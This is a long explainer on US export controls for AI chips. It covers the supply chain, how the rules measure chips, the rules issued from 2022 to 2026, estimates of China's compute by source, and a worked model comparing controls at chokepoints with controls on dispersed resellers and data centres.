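# AI chip export controls: what to target when hardware supply is concentrated and when it disperses

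## How AI chips are made, sold and brought under export control

An export control is a legal limit on what a company may send to a foreign country or buyer. Governments have long used such controls for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, and to the machines used to make those chips. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

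Almost no AI chip is designed and made entirely in the United States. US firms design most AI chips, but factories in Taiwan print the circuits, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. The finished chip may cross several more borders before anyone uses it. A government could intervene at each transfer, and US law now applies to most of them.

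### From the designer to the cloud customer

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is a useful example because analysts use it as a yardstick for compute, the computing power available to train or run AI models. Nvidia's engineers lay out the chip's circuits with specialised design software, for which the think tank MacroPolo lists Cadence and Synopsys as key suppliers. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the design file to a manufacturer. AMD, Google and Amazon, the other leading designers of AI chips, work the same way.

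Making a chip from the design file takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a new chip factory costs $10–20 billion and that equipment accounts for 70–80% of that. Some machines add material to a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, others etch material away, and lithography machines print the pattern. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. The most expensive cost nearly $400 million each. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns, but manufacturers can still use them to make some AI chips, at lower quality and in smaller numbers.

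A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs is called a foundry. The H100's foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. According to NVIDIA's white paper on the chip, TSMC fits 80 billion transistors onto an 814-square-millimetre die (one rectangle cut from the wafer).

A bare die would spend much of its time waiting for data, so the chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. The fastest version of the H100 has five stacks totaling 80 gigabytes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all advanced HBM. A separate manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the stacks and the die on a common base. TSMC does much of this too, using a process it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production and finds that all three have been in tight supply since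 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains how it estimates each large designer's quarterly share of them.

More companies are involved from this stage on. Nvidia supplies H100s on boards of four or eight, and partner companies build the boards into servers with power, cooling and networking. Some servers go straight to a large buyer, while others go through distributors and resellers, who may sell to a second reseller in another country. The servers end up in data centres owned by big cloud companies, smaller firms that rent out AI chips (known as neoclouds), governments or AI developers.

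At the end of the supply chain, a company can rent time on H100s in someone else's data centre and use them over a network. For years, this remote access was largely outside export controls. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a firm providing computing capacity does not ship goods, software or technology to its customer. Under that interpretation, a Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 could still use one in a third country.

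### Item, user and use

BIS can require a licence because of what an item is, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it.

Item-based controls start from the Commerce Control List, which gives every controlled product a code. AI chips and HBM fall under code 3A090. Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on both the code and the destination. The chip rules are strictest for countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China. For advanced chips, BIS also treats a company as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even when the chips go to its office in, say, Singapore.

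Controls on specific users work mainly through the Entity List, a public list of companies and organisations to which exporters may not send specified goods without a licence. IAPS notes that exporters need a licence to send even ordinary chipmaking equipment to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that also designs AI chips.

End-use controls restrict exports based on their purpose. An exporter who knows that a machine will help a Chinese factory make advanced chips needs a licence, even if the machine is too old to appear on the control list and the factory's owner is not on any list of entities. Supercomputers have had an end-use control since 2022. The weakness of these controls is that they depend on what the exporter knows. A customs officer can check a product code and a sales clerk can search a list of names, but the end use is in the future and mostly up to the buyer. End-use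 rules therefore tend to come with know-your-customer checks, which require the seller to establish who the customer is and who owns it.

Exporters can still sell chips that require a licence if BIS, which decides together with other agencies, approves their application. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives a compelling reason. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. The policy also affects how many firms apply, because firms are more likely to apply when they don't expect refusal. When BIS moved one class of chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast 100 more applications a year in its notice in the Federal Register (2026). Licence exceptions let a sale go ahead without an individual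 licence if the exporter meets set conditions.

An H100 can travel from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico and on to a buyer in Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS therefore claims authority over re-exports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. It also applies the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. IAPS gives the example of a Japanese toolmaker that needs a US licence to ship a machine to China because it built the machine using American equipment, software or chips. The rule also covers a chip that a Chinese firm designs and a Taiwanese foundry produces, since the foundry's production lines contain American tools.

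The claim is strong, but its force depends on whether foreign companies and their governments accept it. Japan and the Netherlands have adopted their own equipment controls. The Dutch government stopped EUV machines from going to China after pressure from the first Trump administration in 2019. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the older multilateral body for export controls, has more than forty member states, including Russia, and works by consensus, so new controls there are hard to agree.

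### How the rules measure a chip

A control on "advanced" chips has to define "advanced" with a number, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses two. The legal definitions appear in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score at both lengths. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, its TPP is the highest one.

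For the H100, NVIDIA's product page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips over zeros in the data, and a footnote in the datasheet (NVIDIA (2024)) halves all such speeds for ordinary work. BIS counts only ordinary, or dense, operations. So:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. The area includes every processor die in the package that the foundry made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. For the H100:

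Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

A data-centre chip falls into the stricter of two categories if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The H100 has more than three times the 4,800 TPP threshold and more than three times the density threshold. The less strict category covers chips that fall somewhat short of these figures.

Without the density test, a designer could avoid the controls by selling several small chips, each under 4,800 TPP, for a buyer to wire together. With the test, a chip just below 4,800 TPP stays out of the stricter category only if its die is larger than about 811 square millimetres, almost exactly the size of the H100's. To escape the lower band as well, it would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon. The designer may still sell such a chip, but has to use a lot of scarce foundry capacity for relatively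 little computing power. Chips below 4,800 TPP for gaming and other uses outside data centres are exempt from both categories.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed at 8-bit precision. Legal thresholds can also be converted to this unit. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-headquartered customers, which is about 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each.

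Neither TPP nor the H100-equivalent accounts for memory, but the rate at which data reaches the processor can matter as much as arithmetic speed for running large models. BIS partly addresses this in its January 2026 rule for sales to China, which caps both TPP, at 21,000 (a third more than an H100), and memory bandwidth, at 6,500 gigabytes per second (nearly twice the H100's 3,350).

### The rules since 2022

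- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) brought advanced AI chips, supercomputer projects and a wider range of chipmaking equipment under licence.
- October 2023: A follow-up, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the original chip thresholds with simpler ones based on TPP and performance density.
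- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to HBM and to more foreign-made equipment, and BIS put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and for the weights (the trained numerical content) of some AI models.
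- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and of comparable chips, by moving them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS required licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

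The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding progressively, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems fair for the scope of the rules, which now run from lithography machines to cloud rental, but less so for their severity. Within eleven months of 2026, the same administration eased the sale of one class of chips to China and restricted China's use of chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

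### What the controls are for

Officials have given more than one reason for the controls, and a design that serves one aim well may serve another badly.

Preventing military use is the oldest aim of the controls. A law-firm summary of the December 2024 rules, *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), says they are meant to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapon systems, AI and other computing with military applications. If this is the aim, who uses the chips matters a great deal, and it is a failure if even a modest number reach the wrong laboratory.

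Keeping a lead in AI is a broader goal. The January 2026 rule refers to American technological superiority and to the security benefits of US leadership in AI. When the remote-access rule came out in November, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would help protect that lead. For this goal, the amount of compute on each side matters more than any single shipment, and a control can leak steadily and still succeed if the gap stays wide. The January rule sets a relative limit of this kind by capping shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume that the maker has shipped to US customers.

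A government can also use controls as bargaining power, by offering to release chips in trade talks or by asking an ally for something in return for access. The preamble to the January 2026 rule does not mention this purpose, which fits poorly with the other two. An offer to relax controls is only worth something if the government is prepared to relax them, whereas controls meant to keep chips from an army, or to preserve a lead over many years, work best when buyers and sellers expect them to last.

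### The bills before Congress

So far BIS has done almost all of this by regulation, which a later administration can undo, as happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. Three bills would write parts of the policy into statute. The MATCH Act aims to stop firms in allied countries from selling China the chipmaking equipment that US firms may not sell it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported chips.

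The sponsors of the three chip bills have attached them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, while the Senate was still deadlocked over its own. By November the Senate's text contained all three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. By then the White House had added language on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act, but had not endorsed the package.

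On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to include the three bills in the final version, according to Maggie Eastland, who cited people familiar with the talks. She wrote that the bills had changed little and that the text could come out within days. As of 4 December the negotiators had not released it, and neither chamber had voted on it. The White House usually lobbies for its last changes at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill.

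## Where supply is concentrated, where it is dispersed, and how to choose a target

The three chip bills in the defence package would act at different points in the supply chain, from a few toolmakers to individual exported chips. Each point is a node, meaning any factory, seller, data centre, customer or chip where a government can stop hardware or access to it.

Some nodes matter far more than others. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) uses "chokepoint" for inputs that China needs to make advanced chips and can, for now, get only from the United States and its allies. By this definition, three suppliers in two countries can form one chokepoint as long as their governments act together. A chokepoint lasts only until someone builds a substitute.

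### Counting the nodes

The top of the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the supply of dual-use nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares it with the dual-use items on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate nuclear trade rules. Each of those items has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip supply have between one and three.

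| Layer | Suppliers or nodes | Where most of the flow goes |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | ASML |
| Advanced HBM | 3 | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Leading-edge logic and packaging for the four large US designers | 1 | TSMC |
| AI chip design | 4 large US firms, at least 10 Chinese firms | Nvidia, then Google |
| Server assembly | Probably dozens | No firm estimate |
| Distributors and resellers | No public count | Unknown |
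| Data centres with AI chips | Hundreds at least | Five US companies own over 70% of compute |
| Cloud customers | No public count | Unknown |
| Individual chips | Many millions | Spread across all of the above |

The lower layers are hard to count because those who could count them either don't publish the information or don't have it. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that cloud providers and data centre developers rarely reveal who their customers are or how much capacity each one uses. Governments can lack this information too. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

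Counting firms can mislead because it doesn't show how much of their output goes into AI chips. TSMC makes the processor dies for all four large US designers, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that those designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity in 2024 and 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products. A government that restricted all of the foundry's output would hit those products too, so someone has to work out which orders are AI chips for a barred customer. HBM is easier to target because almost all of it goes into AI chips, and the same four designers took nearly the whole supply in the second half of 2025.

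Counting data centres makes compute look more dispersed than it is, because they vary greatly in size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of global AI compute, with Google alone holding about a quarter. The overseas compute that serves Chinese companies seems even more concentrated. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) reports that three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Researchers find large sites more easily than small ones, so the true share is probably lower. Still, a regulator who knew only that Malaysia has dozens of data centres would badly misjudge how concentrated this compute is. The share of the flow that passes through the largest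 few nodes is a better guide than the number of nodes.

### Four kinds of dispersal

Dispersal happens when hardware, access to it, or the ability to make it spreads across more nodes. People use the word for several processes that call for different responses.

**Chips already sold.** In late 2025 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte shipped a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte had the export permits and a signed agreement barring resale to restricted destinations. The rack later turned up in a data centre in Shanghai, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). This is diversion, the movement of legally sold hardware to a buyer or country barred from having it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, identifies other routes, including purchases by universities.

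After each resale, the original seller knows less about where the chip is. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) considers new production much easier to track than chips that companies have already sold and distributed. Barnett also points out that even if governments can account for most of the world's chips, the rest may be enough for a large unmonitored training run, and the number of unaccounted-for chips can grow even as their share falls.

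Rented chips stay in one place, while their users may be anywhere. Rental is easier to reverse than diversion because a provider can close an account but can't recall a smuggled server. The same company may be involved in both. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean firm with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented capacity to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials suspect that some of the chips themselves also went to China, which Megaspeed denies.

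A country that can make its own chips no longer depends on foreign sellers, and export controls can't take away skills its engineers already have. This ability spreads slowly and unevenly across the supply chain. China has at least ten firms designing AI chips, but they compete for a small supply of advanced memory and manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest of them, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory.

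A developer who splits a training run between several data centres needs no extra chips or new supplier, but can make cluster size a less reliable warning sign for governments. A size threshold like the one in the November 2026 rule depends on smaller clusters being unable to do the work of a large one. If developers can combine many small clusters for frontier training, regulators will have to monitor much smaller sites, or look for the network traffic between them.

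The four kinds also interact. For example, diverted chips may end up in small, hidden clusters, which are more useful to their owners if distributed training works well.

### China's compute by source

Choosing a target requires knowing roughly how much compute reaches China by each route. The most detailed public estimate, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), has a median of 2.8 million H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

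| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |

The four estimates differ in reliability. The estimate for legal imports comes from company filings and sales data, so its range is narrow. The estimate for Chinese-designed chips also starts from reported shipments, but it assumes the chips perform as advertised.

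ChinaTalk estimated smuggling and remote access with Monte Carlo simulations. The analyst sets a plausible range for each uncertain input, and a computer draws from those ranges many thousands of times to produce a spread of totals. The results depend heavily on which cases have become public. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The remote-access simulation includes a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, and that multiplier is little more than an educated guess.

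ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* also estimates the total from the demand side, based on how much compute China's models would need for training and use. The two methods gave roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million. Their agreement lends some support to the total but does little to confirm the split between sources, which is what matters for choosing a target. The demand-side figure is also uncertain, because its largest category for running models rests on ChinaTalk's assumption that Chinese businesses use AI services at about 40% of the US level.

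By November, ChinaTalk had a new model in which remote access supplied about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third. The share fell even though ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented pool rose slightly from April, to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That implies a total of about 6 million, twice the April figure. Some of this growth is new hardware, and some probably comes from the change of model.

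The Institute for Progress also estimates that China will rent about 1 million in 2026, but out of a total of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It expects 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The estimates of how much China rents are therefore fairly close, and much of the disagreement over the rented share comes from different estimates of the total. The amount smuggled is more contested, with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 through 2025 nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute.

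China's share of the world total also depends on what one counts. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips' computing power at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the share of compute that has ended up in China since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's April total, which adds rented chips abroad, was about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted worldwide. All three could be roughly right, since the first measures ownership, the second location and the third use.

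The choice of target also depends on the purpose of the control. The rented share of compute rises from a fifth overall to a third in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which ChinaTalk treats as the compute usable for frontier training. In April ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. A reader objected that the delay wasn't much of a barrier, and the November analysis treats rented clusters as some of China's most useful compute. China also bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed to comply with the 2023 rules. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. A government worried about the use of AI should therefore give those chips more weight than they have in the table.

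### Hubs, and smugglers who change route

"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the standard account of why chokepoints confer power. Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to develop hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service for banks, which the United States used to track terrorist finance and later to help isolate Iran.

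To target a hub, a state needs legal authority over it and institutions that can exercise that authority. The United States only partly meets these conditions for AI chips, because most of the hubs are foreign companies. It has better access to information further down the supply chain, because Nvidia is American and keeps sales records.

Network science gives a second reason to target hubs. Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási (2000) simulated removing nodes from networks in which most nodes have few links and a handful have very many. Removing the best-connected 5% of nodes roughly doubled the average distance between the rest, while removing a random 5% hardly changed it. By analogy, inspecting resellers at random would mostly catch minor ones and leave the network working.

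The analogy is limited because smugglers, unlike the nodes in that simulation, react to an attack. Operations researchers study this problem with interdiction models. In Kevin Wood's "Deterministic Network Interdiction" (1993), written with drug trafficking in mind, an enforcer with a fixed budget decides which links to cut, and the trafficker then moves as much as possible through the remaining links. David Morton, Feng Pan and Kevin Saeger (2007) applied a similar idea to nuclear smuggling. In their basic model, a government installs radiation sensors, and the smuggler, knowing where they are, takes the route with the best chance of avoiding detection.

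These models show why the busiest route is sometimes a poor target. Suppose 80 servers a month travel by one road, and a second, empty road could carry 70. Blocking the first road stops only 10 servers a month. To stop more, the government must block both roads, or a bridge that both use.

### A worked example

The theory suggests a simple rule for comparing targets:

Value = (flow through the node × chance of stopping it × share that cannot reroute) − cost

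The flow must include only the compute that the control reaches. Every AI chip of the H100's type contains HBM, but a ban on selling HBM to China affects only chips made with memory that China imports, so it doesn't affect an Nvidia server in Johor. Cost includes lost sales, staff and friction with allies. To subtract it, one has to express it in the same unit as the flow, as the amount of compute that the government would let through to avoid it.

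The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a barred country could obtain 1.6 million H100-equivalents a year. It would make 1 million at home, using a part that only one foreign company sells, and get the other 600,000 through 200 resellers and small data centres, each handling 3,000.

For the chokepoint, assume an 80% chance of stopping the flow, a 70% share that can't reroute and a cost of 100,000:

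1,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 − 100,000 = 460,000

For the 200 small nodes, assume a 50% chance of stopping the flow at each, a 60% share that can't reroute and a cost of 400 per node, or 80,000 in total:

600,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 80,000 = 100,000

The chokepoint is clearly the better target. But suppose the country develops its own version of the part, so that less of the flow depends on the foreign supplier:

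| Share that cannot reroute around the chokepoint | Value of controlling the chokepoint | Value of controlling the 200 small nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 460,000 | 100,000 |
| 40% | 220,000 | 100,000 |
| 25% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | −20,000 | 100,000 |

The ranking reverses at 25%. In this example, the chokepoint can lose more than half of its effectiveness and still be the better target, mainly because so much of the supply passes through it. Only a fairly good substitute would change the ranking, but a government that waited for one to appear before building the other controls would have none of them ready.

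The value of controlling small nodes also depends on how many of them the government controls, since a buyer turned away by one reseller can go to another. Suppose the share of the flow that can't reroute rises in proportion to coverage, from almost nothing when the government controls a single node to 60% when it controls all 200. Controlling 50 nodes then has a value of −8,750, because the government pays for enforcement while most of the flow moves elsewhere. The value reaches zero at about 89 nodes. At 100 nodes it is only 5,000, one-twentieth of the value of full coverage. A government that plans to police resellers should therefore expect poor results for a long time, and early failure isn't good evidence that the approach can't work.

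Targeting is least worthwhile when every node handles the same amount. If three of the 200 nodes together handled 500,000, and 30% of that flow couldn't reroute, controlling those three at a cost of 15,000 would be worth 60,000. The Johor figures suggest that Chinese rental is closer to this concentrated case.

The two controls may also be worth more together than apart. Closing the chokepoint stops 800,000 there, but 30% of that, or 240,000, gets in another way. If all of it comes through the small nodes, their flow rises to 840,000 and the value of controlling them rises from 100,000 to 172,000. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the same point about the November 2026 rule in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, saying that closing some loopholes makes others more important.

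### How a control changes what it controls

The worked example treats the share that can't reroute as fixed. In practice, people have an incentive to find ways around a control, so the share tends to fall. If it fell from 70% by ten percentage points a year, the chokepoint in the example would be the better target for only four and a half years.

In October 2023, BIS tightened its rules on selling chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, which probably made the trade in chips more dispersed than it would otherwise have been. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that demand for advanced chips then plummeted in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to supply compute to China. McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were all among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their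 economies. The controls can't account for all of this growth, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested heavily in the region, and Malaysia offers cheap electricity and good undersea cables. Chinese companies could next turn to data centres in the United States, because the November rule doesn't yet cover those that rent there.

Controls can also encourage other producers to make substitutes. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the H20 restrictions. Huawei's share would have risen even if its output had stayed the same, so this is limited evidence that the controls increased its production. Still, the restrictions left Huawei with more customers, whose spending can fund better chips.

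A control on a chokepoint can also fail all at once. In the worked example, an 80% chance of stopping the flow could mean that the control works completely in four years out of five and fails completely in the other. With 200 independent nodes, each with a 50% chance of success, the government would almost always stop between 80 and 120 of them. A government that can't tolerate one very bad year might reasonably prefer to target the small nodes, even when their average value is lower.

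Large quantities of HBM can get through quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, as the United States was bringing HBM under control. An H100 uses five stacks, so that month's shipments would be enough for 1.4 million chips, though much of the memory may have been of an older type. Foundries could also clear advanced chips for Chinese designers through self-certification, without a licence, until BIS closed that route in November 2026.

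Small nodes can also fail together if they depend on the same thing. If nobody has told Malaysia's customs officers who imports the chips, they can't check any reseller properly, and 200 nodes offer little more protection than one.

### From one factory to millions of chips

The policies are better placed on a scale of how concentrated their targets are than divided into chokepoint controls and all others. The Dutch block on EUV machines is at the concentrated end and affects a single company. Controls on HBM involve three suppliers, and controls on chip sales involve a handful of designers and their distributors. Licences for data centres involve hundreds of sites, although a few are much larger than the rest. At the dispersed end, location verification (a technical means of checking roughly where a chip is) would apply to each of several million chips.

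Targeting the dispersed end of the supply chain generally gives a government more precise control over who uses a chip and for what, but it requires more information and more cooperation from people outside its jurisdiction. A government can avoid some of this work by making a concentrated supplier responsible for its dispersed customers. The November 2026 rule does this for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for all advanced AI chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, except those going to US-headquartered buyers whose shipments the exporter reports. After the rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. That one instruction affected importers whom the Malaysian government couldn't name, presumably including many with no connection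 to China.

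## The case for controlling the few makers of machines, memory and advanced chips

Advocates of chokepoint controls would apply them near the top of the supply chain, to the companies that every maker of advanced chips depends on. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) argued that controls on chipmaking equipment support all the others, because a ban on selling AI chips to China only matters while China can't make them itself.

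Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. McGuire writes that the most advanced machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron contain parts that only US firms make. The machines are also harder to smuggle than AI chips, which fit in a suitcase. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and fills three Boeing 747s.

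Chipmaking machines are also hard to copy. Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023. McGuire thinks a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no better than the 90-nanometre generation, which dates from 2004 (smaller numbers are newer). ASML's chief executive has estimated that China is 10 to 15 years away from matching the company's best machines. The Senate sponsors of the MATCH Act aim to stop adversaries from buying chokepoint equipment that they can't build themselves, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Sen. Ricketts's office.

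### Lithography, and the older machines that got through

The block on EUV machines is the best evidence for this view. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*, find that no EUV machine has gone to China since the Dutch government began restricting them in 2019. Few controls on any product have a record like that. Yet Fedasiuk and Torres also think Huawei is close to producing millions of advanced AI chips with ASML's previous generation of machines.

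Those are immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Their light is too coarse to print the finest circuits in one exposure, so the chipmaker splits a layer's pattern across several. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometres. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an unsigned argument against the MATCH Act, think that only about 40% of the chips made this way in China work, compared with a usual 80%. At half the normal yield, a factory needs twice as many wafers for the same number of good chips, and each wafer needs more exposures. China can therefore make AI chips without EUV, but it needs a lot of DUV machines.

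McGuire estimates that China bought 15 to 20 immersion DUV machines a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024, about 70% of those ASML sold worldwide. The Dutch government extended its controls to the best DUV machines in 2023 but still lets ASML sell others to most Chinese buyers.

### Parts and servicing

Chipmaking machines need constant upkeep. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes full-time ASML and Tokyo Electron staff at Chinese factories who calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and replace worn parts. The laser in a DUV machine, for example, wears out and needs replacing. A government may still be able to stop this work even when it can no longer take back the machines it allowed to be exported.

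In 2022 the United States barred US persons from supporting advanced Chinese factories, and American toolmakers stopped both on-site and remote maintenance there. Dutch and Japanese firms are still largely free to provide maintenance, even at factories run by Huawei and by SMIC, China's leading foundry. McGuire believes China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML, and ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the affected tools to be inoperable within a year of a full ban.

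ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful. The engineers who service these machines in China are mostly Chinese and could stay to work for the factories, probably at higher pay. Parts would be harder to find, but a Chinese firm such as Beijing RSLaser might supply replacement lasers, and unauthorised copies of other parts are already common. By McGuire's own account, SMIC's most advanced factory has kept running, added capacity and improved its yields despite losing all US support. He attributes that to help from allied firms, which is plausible. But the factory's American etching and deposition machines have presumably been running for four years without their makers' support, so a sudden collapse looks unlikely for those machines. Lithography may be different, because China has much less experience building lithography machines.

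Chinese toolmakers also buy many of their machines' components from abroad. BIS has put most of these toolmakers on the Entity List, which stops US suppliers from selling to them. Japan, the other leading source of such components, doesn't restrict most of them. McGuire considers this one of the worst gaps because it helps China replace the machines that the controls withhold.

### The factory across the street

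Country-wide controls keep a machine out of all of China. If controls cover only named factories, officials must know what each factory makes and keep track of new ones as they open. The United States uses both kinds, blocking a set of advanced tools for the whole country and all US tools for factories it has identified as advanced. Its allies have similar country-wide lists, but they restrict only certain tools at the advanced factories.

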